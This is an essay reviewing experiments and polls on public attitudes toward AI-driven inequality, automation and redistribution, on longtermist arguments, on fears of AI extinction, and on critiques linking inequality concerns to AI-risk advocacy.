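Several experiments have varied some of the things that could make people object to an AI boom, but none has yet varied all of them. Some change only the reason for an income gap. Others change how much consumers gain and workers lose, or what people have just read about AI.

### When AI is the cause of the gap

In *AI-driven income inequality and preferences for redistribution*, Vesely and Amaris (2025), who preregistered their analysis, had 750 people choose the income distributions they preferred. Participants chose more equal distributions when the use of AI could explain the initial differences in income than when it couldn't. Vesely and Amaris call the shift "not dramatic" and don't think it is reason enough by itself to restructure redistribution.

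People who judge a society only by its incomes, whether by the total, the gap or their own rank, have no reason to choose differently when the same gap has a different cause. Even a small shift in their choices therefore suggests that some people care where a gap comes from. They may see AI as an undeserved advantage, or they may expect a gap caused by AI to keep growing, in which case they would be reacting to its future size rather than its cause. The gaps in the experiment came from using AI, which many workers can do. People might react more strongly to fortunes made by owning it.

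Campigotto, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Inequality Aversion in AI-Assisted Routine and Creative Work*, have designed an experiment that could show when AI seems like an unfair advantage. Workers count the zeros in grids of numbers or write a short children's story about space, some of them with a chatbot's help. The better performer in each pair provisionally receives 6 euros and the other receives nothing. A third person, who knows which worker relied more on the chatbot, can then move money between them. The researchers predict that the chatbot will make no difference to how people divide the money for counting, where it looks like a useful tool, but that people will move more money when it helped with the stories, where it looks like cheating. If they are right, the public might object less to people getting rich from automated factory work than from AI-written novels.

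### Cheaper goods and lost jobs

The closest existing test of whether gains for many people can make up for losses to a few is an experiment by Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*. In March 2022 they surveyed 8,033 people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States about a manufacturing firm that was introducing a labour-saving computer technology. Respondents rated their agreement that the firm's decision was fair, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

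A sixth of the participants read only about the losses, with an employee of 20 years warning that up to 150 people would lose their jobs and the rest would have to accept lower wages. Another sixth read that some jobs would go, others would appear and prices could fall, with no numbers. The remaining two-thirds saw four tables with numbers that the researchers varied at random. The average fairness score was 3.23 for the losses alone, 3.68 for the vague description and 3.37 for the tables.

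The tables show how much each gain or loss mattered. The figures below come from the appendix by Magistro and colleagues, and the wages are those that American and Canadian respondents saw. The firm starts with 200 high-skilled and 200 low-skilled workers.

| Difference between two scenarios | Change in fairness score |
|---|---|
| The product gets 20 percent cheaper instead of staying the same price | +0.24 |
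| The product gets 50 percent cheaper instead of staying the same price | +0.33 |
| The firm adds 150 high-skilled jobs instead of none | +0.10 |
| The firm cuts 150 low-skilled jobs instead of 50 | −0.08 |
| Low-skilled pay falls from $30,000 to $20,000 instead of $25,000 | −0.08 |
| High-skilled pay rises from $100,000 to $150,000 instead of $125,000 | −0.01 (could be zero) |

Prices mattered most to respondents. If the effects are additive, moving from the best outcome for workers to the worst lowers the score by about 0.27, and halving the price raises it by more than that. Americans responded only to prices, while respondents in the other three countries also considered jobs and wages.

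The last row is consistent with Lara and Shores's finding that Americans put little weight on incomes at the top. Respondents did not seem to mind larger gains for the winners. But these winners were specialists earning $150,000, and the tables left out the firm's profits.

Respondents had read that the technology would cut the firm's costs, so they could still have inferred from an unchanged price that the owners were keeping the savings. This might explain why the first 20 percent off the price raised the score by 0.24 and the next 30 percentage points added only 0.09. A shopper who cared only about her bill should have valued the larger second cut more. The pattern makes more sense if people mainly wanted the firm to share some of its gain, though they may also have noticed the price cut without paying much attention to its size.

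Some respondents clearly paid more attention than others. After the first table, they had to say how much cheaper the product had become and how many workers the firm had before and after. Halving the price raised the fairness score by 0.44 among those who answered both questions correctly and made no difference among those who got both wrong. The averages therefore understate how strongly people reacted when they understood the numbers. The questions may also have made prices and jobs seem more important than wages in the tables that followed.

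The vague description scored about as high as the most favourable scenario, in which the price halved, 150 high-skilled jobs appeared and only 50 low-skilled jobs disappeared. That scenario scored 3.60. People who hear only that automation has costs and benefits apparently imagine a similar outcome. A politician could gain more support for an AI boom by leaving out the figures than by giving typical ones.

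Even so, support for retraining, a basic income, a tax on automation and five other government policies was essentially the same in all three groups. Retraining was the most popular, averaging about 4 out of 5, and the tax averaged about 3.5. People can therefore become more willing to call automation fair without wanting less help for the workers it displaces. But respondents answered the policy questions only once, after the last table, so the experiment can't show whether a particular combination of gains and losses would have changed their answers.

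Workers fare worse in this experiment than in the opening example, where Ana's income doubles. They lose their jobs or up to a third of their pay, yet average ratings stayed slightly favourable. But the scenario is easier to accept because the job losses were at one factory and most respondents could assume that their own jobs were safe. In an economy-wide boom, few people could judge the change only as customers.

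*Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024) draws on a 2024 survey of more than 9,000 workers in nine countries. It reports that, in an experiment, the prospect of financial incentives for workers improved their view of automation. This result is consistent with workers caring about absolute welfare, but also with their believing that they deserve part of what a new technology earns.

### Optimistic and pessimistic forecasts

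Voters are more likely to hear a politician say that AI will create or destroy jobs than to see a table of gains and losses. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested such statements on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024.

Most people were pessimistic before they read anything. In the control group, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 24 percent expected it to increase them. People also knew little about the technology. Only 24 percent knew that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction, even though a correct answer could earn them money.

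The researchers then showed some respondents a statement by an invented politician. In the optimistic version, the politician forecast higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI. In the pessimistic version, the politician forecast fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with people who read no statement.

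| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No reliable change |

Among respondents shown no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene, so about three in ten were still against it even after seeing the pessimistic forecast. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for a group of policies that Battiston and colleagues label redistribution. The group contains minimum wages, a universal income and unemployment benefits, but also lower taxes on labour, which a voter could support without wanting to take anything from the rich.

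Respondents did not become more worried about their own jobs, so Battiston and colleagues think the respondents were reacting to what AI might do to other people. That fits the sympathy for the poor in Lara and Shores's experiment. However, each statement combined a forecast with a politician's promise, so people who wanted more intervention after reading the pessimistic version may have believed the forecast or just liked the plan.

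The effects were also short-lived. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people about two months later, those who had read different statements no longer differed in the policies they wanted. Although about 43 percent of respondents said they would sign a petition, only around 3 percent did.

Battiston and colleagues conclude that talking about AI brings people's views closer together. The optimistic statement reduced the demand for intervention only among pessimists, while the pessimistic one raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. A survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians by Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez suggests the opposite. They asked whom AI would help and harm, and grouped respondents by the pattern of their answers. A significant portion expected AI to hurt consumers and replace workers' skills, and these people preferred policies that delay job losses to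 policies that help workers adapt. Beliefs about AI already differed along party lines.

*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes four groups of beliefs about AI. Supportive people expected lower prices, better products and tools that assist workers, and they tended to favour retraining and education. The study was a survey, not an experiment, so the beliefs may have shaped people's politics or come from them. For example, someone who already distrusts large companies may expect AI companies to keep prices high.

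The two results are compatible if how much an argument divides people depends on who makes it. Battiston and colleagues used an invented politician, so respondents had no past loyalty to follow. When Verasight attached Bernie Sanders's name to the plan for public ownership of AI stock, Republican support fell by 11 points. An argument about AI that has broad support in an experiment may therefore become divisive once a party adopts it.

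### People who expect to gain

Participants in these experiments mostly receive warnings about losses. But a worker who expects AI to raise her pay has a selfish reason to oppose higher taxes, since she may end up paying them. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports evidence of this from Western Europe, where people in occupations more exposed to AI were less supportive of redistribution and left-wing parties and more supportive of the mainstream right. The paper's explanation is that these workers expect AI to make them more productive and better paid.

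Earlier automation seems to have had the opposite effect. *Social investment, redistribution or basic income* found that Europeans whose jobs were at greater risk of automation were more supportive of redistribution, though not of a basic income. Golin and Rauh report in *The Impact of Fear of Automation* that perceiving a higher risk of losing their jobs to automation changes American workers' preferences for redistribution. In their data, workers who were more afraid favoured higher taxes and more government handouts.

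This contrast makes sense if people want redistribution as insurance. Someone who thinks she may lose her job wants benefits to fall back on, while someone who expects a pay rise doesn't want to pay for them. But only part of the Western European evidence is experimental, and people in AI-exposed jobs may also differ from other workers in income, education or political background. Their views could change quickly if AI began to replace them instead of helping them.

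If the explanation is right, Ben might vote for the boom because it doubles his income, then vote against the tax that would share Chloe's gains with Ana. The first vote would show that he can live with the gap. He might still disapprove of it and oppose the tax because, as a tax on high incomes, it might also reach his own $80,000.

Self-interest doesn't fully explain people's responses, however. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia gave 1,041 working-age British adults three office tasks (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024). Participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two texts were and answered questions about a difficult passage. A random half were encouraged to use ChatGPT, and the others had to work without it.

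Using ChatGPT made people 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to expect benefits from AI, both for themselves and in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to see AI as a serious threat or want the government to limit it. They were no more afraid of losing their jobs, but they became more supportive of government training for everyone who wants it, and slightly more supportive of guaranteed jobs and help for the unemployed.

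Haslberger and colleagues suggest that participants expected to do well themselves but worried about others. This is plausible, but they had registered a different explanation in advance, that using AI would frighten people and make them want protection. The effects also differed greatly between men and women. Men's support for government training rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, while women's didn't change. Support for unemployment benefits rose among men and fell by about as much among women. Men were overrepresented in the sample, so the small average increase in support for benefits may not hold for the whole population.

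In the version published in 2025, Haslberger and colleagues claim more narrowly that using AI strengthens support for policies that help people into work. *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (University of St.Gallen, 2025) gives job guarantees and retraining as examples. It also cautions that the experiment took place when ChatGPT was still new, and that people may fear for their own jobs as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more widely.

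These results may differ from the Western European ones partly because the policies had different costs. Redistribution takes money from people who do well. The British participants were asked whether training, jobs and a decent standard of living were the government's responsibility, and the questions didn't mention tax. People who expect to gain from AI can easily agree that the government should retrain others when nobody has told them what it would cost. To find out how generous they are, researchers would have to ask how much of their own gain they would give up.

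### Experiments under way

*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), a registered trial at Cornell University, comes closer to the question of who owns AI. The plan was to survey 1,500 people between 16 and 27 June 2026. Participants first watch a video on how technology can replace workers, on how it can make them more productive, or on an unrelated economics topic. Later, a random half read that economists think AI may raise the return on assets such as shares and data centres, and that richer households own most of these assets. Questions about wealth inequality and taxes on capital follow immediately.

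The trial's registry entry listed no results as of late October 2026. With about 750 people in each half, the trial should be able to detect a fairly small average effect, about a seventh of a standard deviation. A clear effect would show that people care about concentrated ownership when someone points it out, but not whether they would put up with it in return for a higher income, because participants aren't promised one.

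A Japanese trial, *Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution*, may show whether new information has a lasting effect. The researchers ask participants what share of workers have jobs highly exposed to AI, give them information, and measure their support for redistribution. They plan to ask again in early 2027. A lasting effect would contrast with that of Battiston and colleagues' statements, which was gone after two months.

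### The missing experiment

Magistro and colleagues varied AI's gains and losses, but the winners in their experiment were well-paid employees. Vesely and Amaris varied the source of the inequality. Neither experiment varied how much power wealth brings.

A choice experiment could independently vary the respondent's own gain, the gain of those at the top, the source of the gap and the power it brings. Respondents would choose between pairs of futures built from the features below, with incomes adjusted for price changes.

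| Feature | Possible versions |
|---|---|
| Your household's income | The same as now, 50 percent higher, twice as high, or four times as high |
| Income of the owners of AI companies | 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 times what it is now |
| How the owners got rich | They built companies in open competition, inherited shares, or bribed officials for public contracts |
| What the owners can do with their money | They can fund politicians and control the AI that police and armies use, or an independent body prevents both |
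| Income of the poorest fifth | The same as now, or twice as high |

Without the last row, respondents might assume that Ana has lost her income in a future with enormous fortunes. After each pair, they would also say whether they preferred their chosen future to the present economy, since they could choose the better of two AI futures without wanting either.

The results would show how much a respondent's own income would have to rise to make up for a wider gap between her and the owners. Suppose, using invented numbers, that doubling her own income makes her 20 percentage points more likely to choose a future, and that each tenfold rise in the owners' income makes her 5 points less likely to choose it. A thousandfold rise in the owners' income would then make her 15 points less likely to choose it. To offset that, her own income would have to grow by a factor of 2^(15/20), an increase of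 about 68 percent, so doubling it would be more than enough.

Researchers could then repeat the calculation separately for fortunes that can buy influence and fortunes that can't. If each tenfold rise lowered support by 5 points in the first case and only 1 point in the second, the increase in the respondent's income needed to offset it would fall from 68 percent to about 11 percent. That would mean respondents objected mostly to the owners' power. With 3,000 respondents making six choices each, researchers could estimate how much this power changed the effect of fortunes growing a thousandfold rather than twofold, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

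Some people might object just as much if the owners had earned their fortunes fairly and had no influence. They could care about their own rank or dislike inequality in general. To tell these motives apart, researchers could ask a random half of respondents to judge a society they would never live in, so their own rank shouldn't matter.

Researchers could also vary how certain the gain is. PsyPost's *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* describes an experiment on 3,049 Americans and Canadians that varied the probability that a company's use of generative AI would benefit its workforce overall. Researchers could similarly describe a future in which people's income is certain to double, or one in which it has an 80 percent chance of doubling. This would show how much of people's resistance comes from doubt about receiving the money.

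A laboratory game could replace these hypothetical choices with real money and real limits on power, though the sums would be small. Four people might each start with $10 and vote on whether to switch on a machine that raises three of them to $15 and the fourth to $15, $50 or $200. The fourth person would win that position in a skill contest or a random draw. A majority vote against the machine would be levelling down, since it would cost the other three $5 each.

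In some groups, the fourth person would also be able to cancel the others' extra $5. People who care only about absolute welfare might then vote against the machine to protect themselves, so the result wouldn't show a separate dislike of power. Another version could guarantee everyone's $15 but let the fourth person choose which tasks the others had to do for the rest of the hour. The experimenters could make every task equally long and dull, so that the choice made nobody worse off. If more people voted against the machine in this version than when the fourth person had no power, they would be giving up money to avoid being under someone else's control.

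## How people respond to longtermist arguments about AI risk

Every future that people judged in these experiments, however unequal, still had people in it. Longtermists are more concerned that AI could leave nobody alive to be rich or poor. Their argument that even a small reduction in this risk does enormous good has four steps:

1. People who will live in the future matter, even if they live thousands of years from now.
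2. There could be vastly more of them than there are people alive today.
3. AI could kill everyone or permanently ruin the future in some other way.
4. People alive today can make this less likely.

In surveys, most people agree with the first and fourth steps in general terms, and most Americans now accept the third. People are least convinced by the second, or at least by the conclusion longtermists draw from it.

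### Caring about future generations

A researcher working on a book about longtermism tested these ideas on 403 college-educated Americans, who read two short passages. The first argued that people in the distant future, like people on the other side of the planet, matter no less for being far away. It pointed out that if seven billion people lived in each century until Earth became uninhabitable, the future would contain five million times as many people as are alive today. It proposed faster sustainable growth, an official representative for future generations and work to prevent extinction. The second argued that people should create as many wonderful lives as they can without making existing people worse off, and should eventually settle the galaxy.

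On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), respondents gave the first argument an average of 5.50 and the second 4.28, barely above the midpoint of 4. They also rated the statements below.

| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| People on the other side of the planet matter as much as people nearby | 6.10 |
| We should do more to help future generations | 6.03 |
| People in the distant future matter as much as people alive today | 5.79 |
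| I hope humanity will spread to other solar systems | 4.71 |
| I would accept taxes 5 percentage points higher to help only future generations | 4.25 |

The survey had no control group. Everyone read a persuasive passage before answering, so the averages can't show what people thought beforehand or how much the passage changed their minds. Most of the statements were also one-sided. People tend to agree with statements that sound kind, and few want to say that some people matter less than others. Agreement fell sharply when helping future generations meant paying higher taxes. The difference in responses between the two passages is more trustworthy than the averages, since these problems affected both sets of responses.

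In *Longtermism summary*, DM describes a small pilot survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities that presented two opposing arguments. The first was that we have a special obligation to people who are suffering now, and that it would be heartless to neglect them for people who don't exist yet. The second was that influencing the distant future is much more important than anything else, because so many people could live in it. On average, respondents supported the first argument and rated the second around the midpoint.

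People can put those alive today first and still believe that future people matter just as much. A mother may think a stranger's child matters as much as her own and still feed her own child first. But the longtermist argument depends on people acting in the interests of future generations, sometimes at the expense of people alive today, and many who accept the principle seem reluctant to do that.

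### Whether a larger future is a better one

Respondents in the American survey mostly expected humanity to exist in a thousand years but were unsure about a million. How many people will live in the future is a factual question, but using that number as a reason to prevent extinction also requires the moral view that something of great value is lost if those people never live. Someone could work hard to protect the climate for people who will exist anyway and still see nothing bad in a future where nobody is born.

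To test this view, the survey described two civilisations that would each last a million years. One had ten billion people in every generation and the other had one billion. People were equally happy in both, and neither had problems with resources, pollution or overpopulation. Seventy-four respondents strongly preferred the smaller civilisation, 34 strongly preferred the larger one, and 125 were indifferent.

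Many who strongly preferred the smaller civilisation said that it would have more resources or less crowding, which the question had ruled out, so their answers are weak evidence of whether they think additional happy lives are valuable. Some of the indifferent respondents may also have doubted the premises. But in a separate study, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans directly whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, so people seem unsure about this even when the question doesn't involve overcrowding.

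### When extinction seems uniquely bad

Schubert and colleagues' main experiments used a thought experiment by Derek Parfit. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Almost everybody would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit asked whether the first step, from no catastrophe to 80 percent dead, is worse than the second, from 80 percent dead to extinction.

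With eight billion people alive, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second kills another 1.6 billion. If only deaths count, the first step is worse. If a life that never begins is as great a loss as a death, the second is worse as long as humanity would otherwise have had more than 4.8 billion further lives. The passage in the American survey assumed more than that for a single century.

The table shows the share of participants who judged the second step worse, and so considered extinction uniquely bad. It includes only those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, as most did.

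| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long, wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Two other versions suggest that sympathy for the victims draws attention away from the future. When the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people, 44 percent of the British participants considered extinction uniquely bad. The figure was 47 percent when the catastrophe left people unable to have children but killed nobody. Both versions had effects in the same direction among the American participants, though the second effect could have been due to chance.

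Schubert and colleagues conclude that people often overlook the long-term consequences of extinction. The results support this, since a short reminder of those consequences roughly doubled the share of participants who considered extinction uniquely bad. However, the reminder may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted, and even with it, half of the British participants and most of the Americans disagreed with Parfit.

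Describing a wonderful future changed more minds, but the description combined a world without war, crime or sadness with a statement that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Some participants may have been thinking of that loss rather than of the trillions of people who would never be born. The description also didn't cover how wealth would be divided, so we can't tell whether people would value abundance as highly if it were concentrated among a few.

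### Polls on extinction from AI

Longtermists had been warning about AI for years, but their third step got far more attention in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later, as SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) recounts, a senior safety researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above one in ten. Dario Amodei then called on the top US AI companies to cooperate on slowing down.

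In Politico's poll of 2,064 US adults from 13 to 15 September, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. This included 17 percent who thought it almost certain, 20 percent who called the risk significant and 26 percent who called it moderate (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

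It is hard to tell how much of this was new. An October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults had already found that 53 percent thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41 percent were concerned that some technology would end the human race. That question didn't specify AI, so the rise to 73 percent in September doesn't show that a third of the country changed its mind.

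The clearest signs of change are in concern about AI's risks in general. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports growing concern in a poll from 18 to 21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a similar trend in Britain. But when Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, 53 percent expected more harm, little changed since March. People may have become more worried about a disaster without becoming more likely to expect harm in their daily lives. To measure how the warnings affected belief in extinction, a pollster would need to have asked the same question about extinction shortly before and after 8 September.

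The change since 2023 has been clearer, at least among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals and went from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives. The two measurements were three years apart, so they can't show when liberals' concern rose. Politico's poll found a smaller divide, with 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 percent of Donald Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk.

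Small differences in question wording can affect poll results more than three years of news. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9 percent of US adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22 percent within 50 years. A YouGov poll at about the same time gave no time frame, and 44 percent called extinction somewhat or very likely. The 2026 figures therefore don't measure the share of Americans who expect to die because of AI.

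People can also express concern about AI in a poll without worrying about it every day. Rethink Priorities found that 72 percent of Americans worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. It also found that 4 percent considered AI the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42 percent for nuclear war. Both findings are more than three years old, and opinion on both questions has probably changed since.

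### Doubts about changing the odds

Most people surveyed think humanity can reduce the risk of its own extinction. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans whether humanity could act to reduce the risk at least slightly, and 92 percent said yes. In another of their surveys, 67 percent agreed that society could meaningfully reduce the risk this century. People thought governments were the most able to help and ordinary citizens the least.

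People are less confident about influencing the distant future. The 403 Americans who read the two passages gave an average rating of 5.44 to the statement that there are meaningful ways to affect things a thousand years from now, but only 4.34 for a million years. Over half mentioned climate change or the environment when explaining their thousand-year answers, so many may accept that people can influence the distant future without having AI in mind.

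DM's pilot measured two attitudes that might lead people to reject longtermism. "Presentism" is the view that people alive now should come first. "Pessimistic ability" is the belief that trying to influence the distant future is useless or would make things worse. Both predicted opposition to longtermist policies, such as spending more on addressing threats to humanity's survival rather than on schools and hospitals.

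Part of the link with presentism is almost automatic, since anyone who agrees that the government should focus on people alive now will naturally choose schools and hospitals. The link with pessimism is more informative because it suggests that some people reject longtermism for practical reasons, even if they care about future generations. Evidence that a policy works might persuade them, but another argument about how many people could live in the future would not.

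Someone who prevents extinction this century affects what happens in a thousand years by making it possible for anyone to be alive then, even if she has no plan for the year 3000. People who say that nobody can influence the distant future may also be misunderstanding the argument, because they may be thinking of such plans.

### Unpopular words and weak messages

Neither the name "longtermism" nor the idea it describes is popular. In a test on about 2,100 US adults, one group rated the names of several causes and movements, another rated descriptions without the names, and a third saw both. Longtermism did poorly in all three groups. In a similar test on about 1,200 British adults, longtermism averaged 4.75 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.95 for reducing global catastrophic risks and 6.00 for AI safety.

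A rating of 4.75 is still on the positive side of the scale, so the typical respondent was lukewarm about longtermism rather than hostile to it. The American descriptions also differed in how specific they were, as well as in time horizon. The description of global catastrophic risks listed pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology, while the description of longtermism mentioned only positively influencing a future hundreds or thousands of years away. Respondents may have preferred specific dangers to an abstract aim. A fairer comparison would describe the same dangers in both cases and vary only the reason for preventing them.

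Specific messages also did better in a test of messages about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, published that November. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want the public to demand stronger rules on AI. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

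Of the six themes, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. People more often chose the other three themes as least compelling. Existential risk came last overall but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. Inequality appealed most to people aged 25 to 34.

This method measures which messages people prefer to others, so one has to come last even if someone finds all 18 persuasive. The test also didn't measure whether anyone signed a petition or contacted a politician, and the best-liked theme might not lead to action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility. With only three messages per theme, a single bad one could also pull down a theme's average, as happened with mental health.

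Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that messages about existential risk did badly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger to their own experience. The first explanation fits the results poorly, since messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind and did better. The third explanation is more convincing, because people know what a bomb does and what losing a job is like. The September 2026 warnings may have made extinction from AI feel less remote, but nobody seems to have repeated the test since.

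### Supporting safety without longtermism

A person can reject the first two steps of the longtermist argument and still want to prevent extinction. In Coleman and colleagues' first American survey, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, at 5 percent. A 5 percent chance of a disaster that kills eight billion people amounts to 400 million deaths on average, without counting any future people. Even a risk a hundred times smaller would be a strong reason to act.

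Others may want to protect their grandchildren, or may think it would be terrible for music and science to end. In Coleman and colleagues' research, the most popular reasons for thinking extinction would be bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of the people who died. The duty to future generations is close to longtermism, but a person can feel it without believing that ten billion descendants would be better than one billion.

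Polls also find support for caution among people who have probably never heard of longtermism. In Politico's poll, 48 percent wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, and 31 percent wanted to continue because of the benefits. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. However, some of these people are worried about other dangers. Asked to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

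Support for preventing extinction is weaker when people weigh it against other goals. In Coleman and colleagues' study, 63% of respondents who considered the issue alone agreed that preventing extinction should be society's very highest priority. Another group ranked eight issues, and preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

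Disregard for future people can't fully explain this ranking. The median American respondent said extinction would need to be 30 percent likely this century to become the top priority. That amounts to an expected 2.4 billion deaths among people alive today, far more than the death toll of most problems that governments treat as urgent. People may doubt that spending more would reduce the risk by much, or feel that visible suffering should come first.

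Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's priorities. Some participants first considered a threat to a city of one million people, which made the stakes of human extinction easier to appreciate. This exercise lowered the median probability at which they thought extinction should become the top priority from 20 percent to 9.5 percent, but had no detectable effect on how they would divide resources between extinction and other issues. In another experiment, a short course on multiplying probabilities by stakes didn't change people's priorities either. If people's priorities respond so little to the deaths of everyone alive, adding trillions of future people to the calculation may not change those priorities much.

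For people who do follow the arithmetic, longtermism affects how much they should sacrifice to reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year would postpone cures that could have saved eight million lives. Someone who counts only the eight billion people alive today should accept the delay if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.1 percentage points. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that the future could hold at least 10^16 human lives. For someone who gives all of those lives equal weight, a reduction of one in a billion would be enough to justify the same delay.

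A longtermist and a person who cares only about people alive today would also disagree about how to prepare for a disaster. A shelter that kept a few thousand people alive would save almost none of today's population, so the second person might prefer to spend the money on hospitals. The longtermist might prefer the shelter, because those few thousand could be the ancestors of everyone who lived afterwards.

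## Whether concern about inequality weakens the case for reducing AI risk

Someone who dislikes inequality might resist the longtermist case for reducing AI risk for at least three reasons. She might value a grand future less if a few people would own it. She might distrust warnings about extinction because so many of them come from rich technologists. Or she might think these warnings distract from the harm AI already does, often to people with little money or power. But disliking inequality can also make people more cautious about AI, since they have less reason to risk their lives for a boom that would leave them far behind.

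### The critics and the longtermist reply

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres distrust the technologists and are concerned about present harms. In a 2024 paper they coined the term "TESCREAL bundle" from the initials of seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements drive the race to build AGI and have roots in twentieth-century eugenics.

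Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises Gebru and Torres's case. Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and other current or former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle, and Gebru and Torres think this money has motivated much of the research on AGI. Some prominent people who warn that AGI could kill everyone also say its benefits are worth the risk. The environmental damage and unsafe products from this work harm marginalised groups most. Gebru and Torres argue that companies can call the work "AI safety" while "centralizing power, and evading accountability". They add on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, that racism, classism and other attitudes of the eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI.

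In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp make a narrower argument. They accept that future people matter and that AI has long-term risks, but they object to reasoning in which even a 1 percent chance of affecting countless future generations outweighs anything that affects only the present. By that reasoning, no human rights violation today could take priority. They also think extinction is a convenient worry for AI companies, because profits continue if AI stays under control and nobody will care about profits if it doesn't.

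This last point is a stronger objection to safety research than to a pause. A company can fund research while it keeps selling its products, but a pause would cost it money right away.

Longtermists can reply that extinction would kill rich and poor alike, so preventing it protects both, whoever pays for the work. A movement's origins also don't determine whether its warnings are true.

The reply is right about extinction but leaves out who gains from taking the risk. If Chloe gets 93 percent of the income from the boom while Ana and Ben face the same chance of dying as she does, taking the risk is unfair to them, even though the disaster would affect everyone equally. This unfairness is a reason to object to building dangerous AI, and it doesn't weaken the case for preventing extinction. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems with limited, well-defined purposes instead of AGI,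 a policy that many people who fear extinction would welcome.

Inequality between countries is a harder problem for longtermism. Torres has criticised a passage in a doctoral thesis by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who argued that saving a life in a rich country might do more for future generations than saving one in a poor country. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* defends him. Beckstead valued the two lives equally in themselves, and he limited the claim to cases where all else is equal. In practice all else isn't equal, because donations go further in poor countries. Beckstead was also giving thousands of dollars to fight global poverty while living on about $20,000 a year as a student.

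This answers the charge that Beckstead cared little about the poor. But under his argument, whose life we should save can still depend on how much influence each person has on the future, and wealthier people tend to have more. Someone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to reject longtermism, but not a reason to ignore the risk of extinction.

### Whether distrust makes people dismiss the danger

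Many people distrust AI companies. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In that survey, 42 percent thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 percent thought they did. In a focus group, a participant from Illinois complained that rich people and "tech bros" just see dollar signs.

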